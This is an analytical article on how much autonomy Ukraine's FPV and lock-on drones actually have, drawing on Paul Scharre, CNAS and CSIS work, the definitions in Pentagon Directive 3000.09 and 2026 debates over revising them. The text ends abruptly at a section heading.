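# Paul Scharre and CNAS on how much autonomy Ukraine's drones have

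## What autonomy means in a drone, and who decides what

Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the Russia-Ukraine war, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Many of these are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually to crash into a target. Manufacturers and armies often call the newer models autonomous. The word can mean that a drone holds its course without satellite navigation, or that it picks out a vehicle and destroys it without anyone approving the attack, so it is easy to mistake a claim about one ability for a claim about the other.

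Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense and foreign policy think tank, and has written two books on military technology, *Army of None* and *Four Battlegrounds*. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he described the drones on Ukraine's front lines as remotely controlled "for the most part."

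### Why the war pushes toward autonomy

An ordinary FPV drone needs a two-way radio link to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. Jamming is radio interference that cuts this link or blocks satellite navigation. Terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can also cut the link, which Bondar and Mande call a tether. Most drones that lose it fall out of the sky or drift off course.

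Pilots tend to lose the drone's video as it nears the target, when they need it most. Armies put jammers on or near the things they most want to protect, and a drone diving at a vehicle drops behind trees and buildings that block the signal from its distant pilot. Software aboard the drone needs no link, so it can take over for this last stretch.

Labor is the other pressure toward autonomy. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single FPV drone hitting a target: a pilot for each drone in the group, an operator watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the decisions. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Skilled pilots take time to train, and each army hunts the other's crews. Bondar and Mande conclude that software is the only solution. Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones on long fiber-optic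 cables, which radio interference can't affect, but those drones still need pilots.

### Five jobs in one attack

Suppose a unit wants to destroy a supply truck on a road some way behind the front. A person or a machine has to get the drone to the road, find an object there, identify it as an enemy truck rather than a farmer's, decide to attack it, and steer the drone until it hits. The table shows who does each job in five kinds of system.

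| Job | Piloted FPV drone | Drone with autonomous navigation | Lock-on drone | System with a human on the loop | Autonomous weapon, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the road | Pilot | Software | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Finding an object | Pilot, on video | Pilot, on video | Pilot, perhaps with software cues | Software | Software |
| Identifying it as an enemy truck | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, perhaps with a software label | Software | Software |
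| Deciding to attack it | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | Pilot or commander | Software, while a person watches and can stop it | Software |
| Steering to impact | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software | Software |
| Class under Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous at most | Semi-autonomous at most | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |

With autonomous navigation, the drone finds its own way to an area, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images, but doesn't choose what to attack. Target recognition software labels objects in the camera picture as, for example, "tank" or "truck," and may suggest them to the operator. If it is added to any of the first three systems, the person still decides what to attack, because they can ignore the label. With lock-on, also called terminal guidance, a person picks the target and the software steers the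 drone to it over the last stretch, even if the drone loses its link to the operator.

Real drones combine these features. For example, a drone might navigate by itself, identify a truck, and home in on it after a person presses a button. Nearly everything is automated, but there is still a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens.

Saying that a drone's software "decides" to attack a truck means only that the attack starts when the camera picture matches a stored description of a target, with no person approving that particular truck. A person still chose the stretch of road, set the drone to look for trucks and launched it.

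With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The person needs a communications link to do this. If jamming cuts that link, the system works like the one in the last column, unless its designers made it break off the attack when it loses contact.

A swarm is a group of drones that use software to coordinate their behavior with each other, so a hundred FPV drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm. Scharre said in the 80,000 Hours interview that even 10,000 drones that each found their own targets would be very different from 10,000 working cooperatively.

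### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

The directive binds only the American military, not Ukraine's or Russia's, but its vocabulary is the most exact available, and it emphasizes one of the five jobs.

Under the revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by "an operator." The 2012 version had "a human operator," as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. Dropping "human" changes little, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The definition also covers systems with a human on the loop who can override an attack, under the name "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system."

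A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the Department of Defense's definition, its software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target at the end, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

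A lock-on drone that has lost its link is still semi-autonomous, because the classification depends on who selected the target, and a person did that before the link was lost. People often miss this because the drone looks autonomous when nobody is flying it and nobody can call it back. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, are also semi-autonomous.

That class includes homing munitions that lock on only after launch, so long as the crew's tactics and procedures maximize the probability that the selected target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. The label therefore depends on how people use the weapon as well as on what its software can do. A drone sent after one known truck fits the description well on an empty road but badly in traffic. If the software loses the truck behind some trees and locks onto another, the software has selected the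 target.

Until 2023 the directive did not define "specific target group," so "all enemy trucks" could have been read as a group that an operator had selected. Under the revised glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his line-by-line notes on the revision, Scharre (2023) called this the most significant clarification in the document because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. A drone sent to hit any truck on a road is therefore autonomous, even if the person who sent it chose the road carefully.

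The hand-flown FPV drone, at the other end of the range, is hard to classify. The directive does not apply to munitions that the operator guides manually. It gives laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples, and a drone that a pilot flies into a truck is much like these. Human Rights Watch (2023), however, gave remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons. The directive does cover remotely operated armed platforms, so it probably covers a reusable drone that drops bombs. Neither kind of drone is an autonomous weapon, whether or not the directive covers it.

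In the American military, how much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on whether it is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons go through ordinary procurement. Most autonomous ones need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar group of three officials before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Scharre called an escape clause. He also pointed to a new rule that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

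Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of revising the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Largely for that reason, Human Rights Watch found the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop either. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which American diplomats described in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that many in the US military believe humans should stay in the loop but that this is "not actually official US policy." But in June 2026 a Defense Department official said in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, that under the directive a human operator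 "has always been in the loop." That may describe American practice, but it is wrong about the text, which includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without a human operator.

### Scharre's own definition, and the comparison with cars

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an autonomous weapon is one that is "making its own decisions on the battlefield about who to kill." This is blunter than the definition used by the Pentagon, where he once worked. Both definitions are about a weapon choosing its own target, but the Pentagon's also covers a weapon that attacks an empty truck.

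He then compared drones with cars. Drivers have received a series of partial features, such as intelligent cruise control, lane keeping, automatic braking and self-parking, rather than the fully self-driving car, perhaps without a steering wheel, that is easy to imagine. He argued that militaries are also automating piece by piece how they find targets, process them, present them to decision-makers and carry out attacks.

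The comparison with cars explains why there may be no single day on which Ukraine's drones become autonomous, and why a drone with one clever feature should not count as self-driving. But driver assistance leaves a person in the seat who can grab the wheel, while nobody can take over a lock-on drone in its last seconds if it has no link. Cars also have no feature that stands out in importance as much as the decision to attack does in a drone. A drone maker can automate the other four of the five jobs and the drone will still be semi-autonomous. Automating the decision to attack would make it autonomous, and that can be done with a software change that the enemy, or a journalist examining the wreck, might never notice.

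### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue the update and required a review every year after that. The stated aims were to keep up with fast-changing AI and to ensure that the military adopts systems that respect the chain of command. Trump left the definitions to the Pentagon.

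Bondar and Mande want the central definition rewritten. They argue from the directive's own test, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can "select and engage" just as a drone can, and they expect it will soon do so without an operator in the loop. Yet officials still look for autonomy in the drone itself. CSIS therefore proposes to define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as the software that commands one. The paper's model for such command software is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas.

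Bondar and Mande have found a gap, because the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," which could leave out a targeting program on a server. But their proposal would reclassify less in Ukraine than it first seems to. If command software picks out a truck and a commander approves the strike, a person has intervened, so the software falls outside even the wider definition. The paper is also inconsistent about autonomy. They write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

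Others would keep the existing categories but define them more precisely. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Tan (2026) asks the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be. In his example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. This raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. A commander selected the formation, but software would determine which tanks had belonged to it, and Tan thinks this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment.

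Tan shares some of the CSIS worry. He accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any one weapon, and he wants the update to address AI that plans and recommends attacks. He and CSIS disagree over whether to redraw the main definition or add cases to it. For drones in Ukraine, his tank problem is more pressing, because it can arise with a single drone and a single truck once a few minutes pass between a person's choice and the software's search.

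It is unclear whether the Pentagon has carried out the order. A search in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no revised text, though one may exist. A Pentagon memo of November 30 sets deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, but the milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) do not mention the directive.

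In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require that human operators be able to supervise and halt autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind each system's target selection. Outsiders trying to establish who chose a target in Ukraine rarely have such records.

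## What Scharre and CNAS have argued since 2023

CNAS takes no institutional positions, so "the CNAS view" of Ukraine's drones means the views of a few authors, mainly Scharre and Stacie Pettyjohn. Pettyjohn was directing the center's defense program when she wrote its long study of the subject. She and Scharre both hold that people fly nearly all of the drones and that drones that choose their own targets are rare, if they exist at all. They differ on what obstacles such drones face.

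### *Four Battlegrounds* and *Evolution Not Revolution*

Scharre (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds*, argued that data, computing power, talent and institutions define the struggle among China, the United States and Europe over artificial intelligence. The book came out on February 28, 2023, four days after the first anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion, so he finished it before the war's second year. Neither army flew FPV drones in large numbers until well into 2023.

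That makes the book a poor guide to Ukraine's drones, but Scharre returned to its point about institutions in his later comments on the drones. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China will have roughly the same AI technology, so how well each military adopts it will matter more.

In the CNAS report *Evolution Not Revolution*, Pettyjohn (2024) examined how both armies had used drones up to about September 2023. Scharre was one of four experts who reviewed the study in detail. Pettyjohn worked mostly from secondary sources, such as think tank studies, press articles, and videos and photos on social media. She also interviewed American and NATO officials and experts on the two armies, but did no field research in Ukraine. Because both sides post videos as propaganda, and almost all of them show hits, she treats a video as evidence that a certain drone attacked a certain kind of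 target, but not of how often such attacks succeed.

Pettyjohn found that people remotely piloted most of the drones, and that the drones worked in "stacks" rather than swarms. In a stack, several drones share the same airspace at different heights so that they don't collide. The highest one, which can stay up longest, watches for targets. When its crew spots something, a second crew sends a lower drone to confirm the target and get its exact position. A third crew then attacks with an FPV drone, or an artillery battery fires. Each drone has its own crew, and the crews coordinate by text chat or phone, though from the ground a stack can look like a swarm.

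The networks behind the drones were also less automated than many people assumed. Soldiers typed enemy positions by hand into Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield map, and uploaded drone footage daily rather than live. A very fast strike is not evidence that software chose the target, because Ukrainian troops using Kropyva, a second map application that soldiers call "Uber for artillery," could attack as little as 30 seconds after receiving a target's coordinates from a drone.

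Pettyjohn was more tentative about artificial intelligence itself. Both armies claimed to use it to help drones hit their targets, but "likely its use is limited," she wrote. Reports that some attack drones had autonomous abilities were hard to verify. She thought most one-way attack drones probably had either a human operator or preset coordinates. Most of Russia's long-range Shahed drones used preset coordinates. A person chooses the spot such a drone will hit before it is launched, so it flies there without anyone steering it and doesn't search for a target.

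The way the two sides fought each other's drones supports her finding about pilots, so the finding doesn't depend on what manufacturers or armies say about their software. Both sides used AeroScope, a tracking system from the Chinese drone maker DJI, to locate DJI drones and their operators from more than 20 miles away, and then attacked the operators. Ukraine put its FPV pilots through a month of training that 30 to 40 percent of them failed. Neither the attacks nor the training would make much sense if the drones could operate without pilots.

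### What has dated in the 2024 report

Pettyjohn argued that drones were most important for finding targets for howitzers, and that even large numbers of small drones could not match artillery fire. A standard American 155mm shell holds almost 24 pounds of explosive, while an FPV drone carries about three.

This ranking has not lasted. Eric Schmidt and a co-author wrote in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Schmidt, 2025), a Foreign Affairs essay that CNAS excerpted on its site, that drones had largely supplanted antitank missiles, mortars, tanks and "even artillery." By their figures, Ukrainian drones caused 80 percent of Russia's casualties and destroyed nine of every ten tanks and armored vehicles it lost. The essay discloses that Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But the CSIS estimate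 that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions also suggests that they have become a main weapon.

A shell still carries far more explosive than a small drone, but there are now many more drones. Pettyjohn described Ukraine producing thousands of FPV drones a month, and it now uses hundreds of thousands. She had expected the size of drone attacks to be limited because each drone needed a pilot, but Ukraine found many more pilots. Schmidt and his co-author measured a unit's power by its number of skilled drone operators, which is hard to reconcile with the "automated warfare" of their title. Their essay contradicts what Pettyjohn wrote about artillery but supports what she wrote about pilots.

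### Scharre's "small technical step"

Three weeks after Pettyjohn's report, Scharre (2024) took a much more alarmed view in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, an article in Foreign Affairs. He described the aerial drones and drone boats in the war as "currently remotely controlled," but wrote that the technology for an autonomous weapon certainly existed and that building one that searches for and selects its own targets was "a small technical step." He thought jamming and the hunt for drone operators would push armies to take that step, so the time left to agree on rules was running out.

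The two claims are compatible, since one describes the drones of early 2024 and the other how easily their makers could change them. But if the change was so easy, why hadn't the two armies made it on a large scale? Both were short of skilled pilots and losing drones to jamming, and the change would have solved both problems.

Pettyjohn offered an answer five days later in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024), an article for the national security site War on the Rocks. Fully autonomous drones seemed to be the exception, which suggested to her that they were either very expensive or did not work as promised. She thought the second far more likely. Software recognizes objects fairly well against open sky or sea, but much less well on the ground, where the enemy is hiding and, in this war, uses so many variants of equipment that it would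 be hard to train a program to recognize them all. Soldiers would also have to trust the software.

So the step is small for an engineer building a drone to attack whatever matches a stored description, but much larger for an army that needs the match to be right. Scharre's own article supports this reading, since he doubted that an algorithm could tell a combatant from a farmer guarding his land with a rifle. His phrase is a fair warning about what somebody could build, but it is little guide to how soon armies would rely on the result. His sense of urgency was also based partly on one Ukrainian company's claim to have fielded such a drone, though he noted that nobody had independently verified the drone's reported autonomous attacks.

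Pettyjohn's reasoning also has a weakness. She pointed out that only the operator can tell whether a drone chose its own target, because a drone crashing into a truck looks the same either way. If so, outsiders' having seen few autonomous attacks is weak evidence that few took place. Her evidence about staffing is stronger because outsiders could observe it. Ukrainian assault squads had nearly as many drone operators as infantrymen, and each drone usually needed two people, one to navigate and handle communications and one to steer. An army with plenty of reliable self-targeting drones would not tie up so many soldiers this way. This is good evidence that such drones were uncommon, but it can't rule out a few dozen.

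She concluded that there were "few if any fully autonomous drones in this war," but said this could change "in the next year or two." She expected the change to be gradual. For example, an unarmed drone might pick out possible targets, and a person would check them before an armed drone attacked.

She also saw value in more limited kinds of autonomy. She thought lock-on software for FPV drones, which Ukraine was still developing, would be "a notable breakthrough" because it could defeat jamming and reduce the skill that pilots need. She urged the United States and Europe to help Ukraine build it, since Russia had been slower to put commercial software into its weapons. In her view, there was no need to fear lock-on, because it controls only a short stretch of flight and the Javelin antitank missile already had it.

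### The limits Scharre proposed

Scharre thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic because no major military power would accept it. In the Foreign Affairs article he proposed five narrower measures:

- a minimum standard of human involvement, under which the person authorizing an attack must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether it is lawful
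- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- shared methods for testing military AI
- an agreement among nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons
- rules for encounters between autonomous drones, modeled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea

The ban on targeting people matters most for Ukraine. Scharre argued that software would have trouble recognizing a civilian or a soldier who is trying to surrender, and that the harm would far exceed the military value. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that soldiers can escape a weapon that targets tanks by climbing out and running, but they can't do the same with a weapon that targets people, because "you can't stop being a person."

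He also admitted there that Ukraine is a hard case for his proposal. Both armies use drones to chase individual soldiers, and jamming gives them a military reason to let the drones complete attacks without an operator. He thought this need was less critical than, for example, destroying enemy radars while communications are jammed. A Ukrainian unit facing an infantry assault might disagree, and Scharre said that anyone asking Ukraine to give up a useful weapon had "better have a really strong case."

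Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers arms such as land mines and blinding lasers. Scharre called the convention's procedure "a recipe for dysfunction" because all participating governments must agree and both Russia and the United States opposed a ban. In November 2023, supporters of a ban turned to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. One of its committees voted to ask the secretary-general for a report, which supporters of a ban hoped would lead to treaty negotiations.

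The convention's members were scheduled to hold a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A search in early December found no account of what it decided about autonomous weapons. Because the conference works by consensus, it could not have adopted a treaty if Russia or the United States objected.

### The 2025 article on the "autonomous arms race"

By January 2025 both governments were making larger claims. Russia's defense minister had said AI-powered drones were playing a pivotal role, and Ukrainian officials were promising "real drone swarm uses" within the year. Samuel Bendett, an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, and David Kirichenko of the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, assessed such claims in *Battlefield Drones and the Accelerating Autonomous Arms Race in Ukraine* (2025). The Modern War Institute at West Point published the article, and CNAS listed it among its commentary.

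Bendett and Kirichenko cited Ukrainian officials who said their forces were already using dozens of domestically made AI systems that helped drones reach targets without a pilot in heavily jammed areas. They thought a country fighting for survival would often put the need for such systems ahead of ethical worries about autonomous weapons.

Bendett and Kirichenko were more skeptical about drones that choose whom to attack. Some Russian technical experts said that flying robots that pick their own targets were already killing people, but they usually gave no technical details. Bendett and Kirichenko thought the experts were probably describing something more limited: image recognition and lock-on after a person has approved the strike. The article cites no evidence from wreckage or software to support this interpretation. The Russians could easily have confused the two, though, since troops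 under attack can't see whether a person or the drone picked the target.

The article's best example of the difference between "unmanned" and "autonomous" is a December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade assaulted Russian positions using only ground robots, some with machine guns, and FPV drones. But people controlled the dozens of machines remotely, and the operation needed a large crew.

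### The 80,000 Hours interview and its forecast

Luisa Rodriguez recorded her 80,000 Hours interview with Scharre on October 23 and 24, 2025. It came out on December 17, the same day as CNAS's notice, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025). His description of Ukraine had barely changed in the almost two years since the Foreign Affairs article. He said that tens of thousands of drones were at the front, that people controlled most of them remotely, and that the drones were not really cooperating. His description did not include the swarms that Ukrainian officials had promised for 2025.

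He explained that this matters because an army needs 10,000 people to fly 10,000 drones. (By Pettyjohn's count of two operators per drone, it would need 20,000.) With autonomy, one person could launch 100 drones and tell them where to go and what to do. Training another pilot takes time and money, while copying software costs almost nothing, so an army that moved the pilot's skill into software could field as many drones as its factories could build.

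Even so, Scharre expected the change to be slow. His forecast covered militaries in general and had three stages:

| Time from late 2025 | Approximate dates | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | More drones with gradually more autonomy; probably some isolated autonomous weapons, but not in large numbers |
| 15 to 20 years | 2040 to 2045 | Small swarms that scout or strike targets humans have approved; wider use of autonomous weapons |
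| 30 to 40 years | 2055 to 2065 | Something close to war at machine speed, in which people may no longer be able to manage the tactics |

Some Chinese scholars call the last stage a "battlefield singularity," when combat becomes too fast for people to control. Scharre compared commanders in such a war to coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general plan but can't step in during play.

When Rodriguez asked why this would take decades, Scharre said the biggest barrier was adoption. Officers have to imagine a new way of fighting, get the equipment through procurement, and work out how to use it. Professional identity can also slow adoption. The US Air Force has its drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in a kind of cockpit on the ground. The US Army, which cares less about pilots, calls its drone pilots operators and adopted automatic takeoff and landing sooner, with nearly the same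 aircraft.

These are mostly the habits of a large military that is not fighting for its country's survival, so the forecast probably fits the United States better than Ukraine. Volunteers and small companies built much of Ukraine's drone force, and its units find out within days whether a new drone works. Scharre acknowledged some of this, saying that what works on the battlefield ultimately decides how militaries change, and that an army in a war like this one can get good data by testing autonomous systems, which is much harder in peacetime.

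Scharre's first stage, in which isolated autonomous weapons will probably appear within 5 to 10 years, also leaves open whether a few had already appeared by 2025. His timeline is slower than Pettyjohn's from March 2024, when she thought the picture could change within a year or two, though she was describing a possibility and he was describing what he expected.

Later in the interview, Scharre gave another reason to doubt the long timelines. He said the pace of AI progress kept surprising him, and that things he would once have guessed might come by 2040 were already happening. A search for his 2026 statements found nothing as detailed on Ukraine's drones, so it is unclear whether another year of rapid progress has led him to shorten the forecast.

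## The case that limited autonomy already matters more than they said

In February 2024 the evidence favored the skeptics. The previous fall, reports had credited Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout, two small attack drones, with AI that could identify targets and home in on them. After more than four months at the front, neither had made a measurable difference, according to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*. Russia may even have withdrawn the Lancet's targeting software. The journalist David Hambling noticed that videos of Lancet operators' screens no longer showed the words "target locked" or the box that followed the target. He suggested that Russia had released the software too early, and Pettyjohn and two other experts thought he was probably right.

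Pettyjohn also doubted that AI would spread in this war, because both armies preferred to buy cheap drones in bulk and accept that many would not get through. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, thought imperfect software could still be worth having: "In many cases 20 percent is good enough."

The cost turned out to be low. By early 2025 The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, had a lock-on module in serial production for about $50 to $100, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar said at a CSIS event in May 2025, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, that an ordinary FPV drone cost $200 to $1,000. A $100 module adds a fifth to the price of a $500 drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, for example from 15 percent to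 19 percent.

A person still picks a lock-on drone's target, so Scharre and Pettyjohn would not count it as choosing for itself. But if a truck is parked beside a jammer, an ordinary FPV drone attacking it will probably lose contact with its pilot and crash, while a lock-on drone will keep coming. That difference matters more to the truck's crew than who picked the target. Lock-on therefore weakens the defense of the most valuable targets, since those are the ones jammers guard.

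### Where the CSIS hit rates came from

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Frontline operators told her that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. She reported that lock-on, which CSIS treats as a form of autonomous navigation, raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed on these figures. The figures are informed estimates rather than trial results, and companies have an interest in high ones.

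A large improvement is plausible, though. Russia's portable jammers protect an area of about 200 to 300 meters around a valuable target. Target recognition software once worked from about 300 meters, but by early 2025 it averaged about one kilometer in combat. A pilot can therefore lock on before the drone enters the jammed area, and the software then flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters, as Bondar explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Pilots also face signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck going 60 kilometers an hour travels 33 to 50 meters. Software aboard the drone avoids this delay.

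Lock-on also eases the shortage of pilots. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS, whereas many trainees failed Ukraine's month-long FPV course. Someone still has to fly the drone to within about a kilometer of the target, so the two skills are not fully comparable, but the software takes over the hardest part of the flight.

### How many drones it takes to get a hit

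If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the expected number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate.

| Hit rate | Drones per hit, on average | Chance that at least one of two drones hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 19% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 51% |
| 50% | 2 | 75% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 91% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 96% |

At the CSIS hit rates, lock-on cuts the number of drones needed per target from between 5 and 10 to fewer than 2. Bondar puts it at one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent without lock-on. But she also wrote that lock-on makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits only an original rate of about 20 percent. Starting from 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

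The starting point matters this much because pilots differ widely in skill. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, reported an improvement from between 30 and 50 percent to around 80 percent, which is only 1.6 to 2.7 times as good. Lock-on may therefore help a novice greatly and an expert much less.

Attempts are also often not independent, because whatever defeats the first drone, such as fog or good camouflage, will often defeat the second. Suppose that lock-on hits 95 percent of the time against exposed vehicles but 15 percent of the time against hidden ones, and that three-quarters of targets are exposed. The average hit rate on a first attempt is 75 percent, so if attempts were independent, each target would take about 1.3 drones. But hitting every target would take an average of about 2.5 drones each, because the hidden ones need so many.

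### What the hit rates leave out

CSIS does not break down its rates by target or weather, or make clear whether they include drones that never got close enough to lock on. If only 60 percent of drones get that far and 75 percent of those hit, the true rate is 45 percent, which would still be about three times what most crews were achieving.

A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. Operators expect lock-on to strike within a "reasonable radius," so the drone will probably reach a tank but may miss its weak points. The widely used VGI-9 lets the pilot nudge the drone toward thinner armor, but only while the link lasts. Comparing hits therefore overstates the software's performance relative to a skilled pilot with a good video link, who can aim more precisely.

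Weather is a problem too. *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (DroneXL, 2025) describes a test in which light rain sent a Ukrainian drone called the D4 off course, and it took 20 minutes to find its target. The article presents this as a sign of resilience because nobody had touched the controls, but few small FPV drones could fly long enough to make a 20-minute detour.

Soldiers are less enthusiastic than manufacturers. A frontline pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was still raw and worked poorly against moving targets, although the VGI-9 can supposedly hit vehicles going 80 kilometers an hour. Another interviewee said the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. Both armies also keep adding defenses that lock-on can't overcome. Arab News' *From AI to Starlink* described nets over roads near the front, cages on trucks, and machine guns as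 a last resort. A hit rate from 2024 may therefore not hold in 2026, with or without the software.

### How many drones have lock-on

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that this figure included only the drones that definitely had AI guidance and that the real total might be much higher.

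She also estimated that Ukraine's military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Ukraine never published such a goal, though people sometimes repeat the estimate as an official one, and there is no public figure for the share it reached. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the defense minister at the time as saying that the armed forces were due to receive 3 million FPV drones that year. Half of that would have been 1.5 million lock-on drones, and nothing published since suggests production on that scale.

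The number of hits depends heavily on the share of drones that have lock-on. Suppose piloted drones hit 15 percent of the time and lock-on drones 75 percent, the midpoints of the CSIS ranges. Of every 1,000 drones in 2024, 5 would have had lock-on, and they would have made about 4 of the 153 hits. If 500 had lock-on, they would make 375 of 450 hits. The total would roughly triple, a very large gain but far short of the "twelve-fold increase in killing power" that Breaking Defense expected from the same change. If lock-on drones hit only four times as often as piloted ones, equipping half the fleet would multiply the total by just 2.5.

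### Lock-on and interceptors in daily use

By 2026 lock-on was no longer experimental. Dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's AI-guided drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective." He was talking about AI in general. Better guidance could account for only a small part of that gain, because a drone that hits 10 percent of the time can hit at most ten times as often.

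The software still takes over only for the final several hundred meters, according to a May 2026 report by the British military broadcaster Forces News, relayed in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. Bondar had said a year earlier that Ukraine's developers had reached a "glass ceiling" because they built on free, publicly available models and lacked the money for deeper research. The evidence since then mostly shows more units getting an ability that already existed.

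Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, backs two of the better-known newcomers. One is the Bumblebee, made by Perennial Autonomy, which he founded as Project Eagle. Janes, a defense publication, said in a headline that tens of thousands of Bumblebees were in Ukraine. Even 90,000 would be only 3 percent of the FPV drones due in 2025, and the count doesn't show how often crews used the drones' software. In January 2026, the US military arranged to buy a second version of the Bumblebee to destroy hostile drones or follow them back to their operators.

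The other is the Hornet, which Ukraine has used against Russian supply lines. It may fly up to 100 kilometers with a five-kilogram warhead and cost less than €5,000. The German newspaper *Bild* attributed those figures to an unnamed source, according to *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics*, an article in the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

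Software has an easier task in the air. Russia launches Shaheds by the hundreds, but they are easier to recognize against open sky, and destroying one doesn't require telling a soldier from a civilian. In 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor drone shot down a Shahed over Kharkiv Oblast in a combat trial. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, said the system had automated 95 percent of the process from launch to destruction. He did not explain what the percentage measured. The operator's one click may be a small part of the work, but a human is still in the loop if that click approves the attack.

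### The search for a human on the loop

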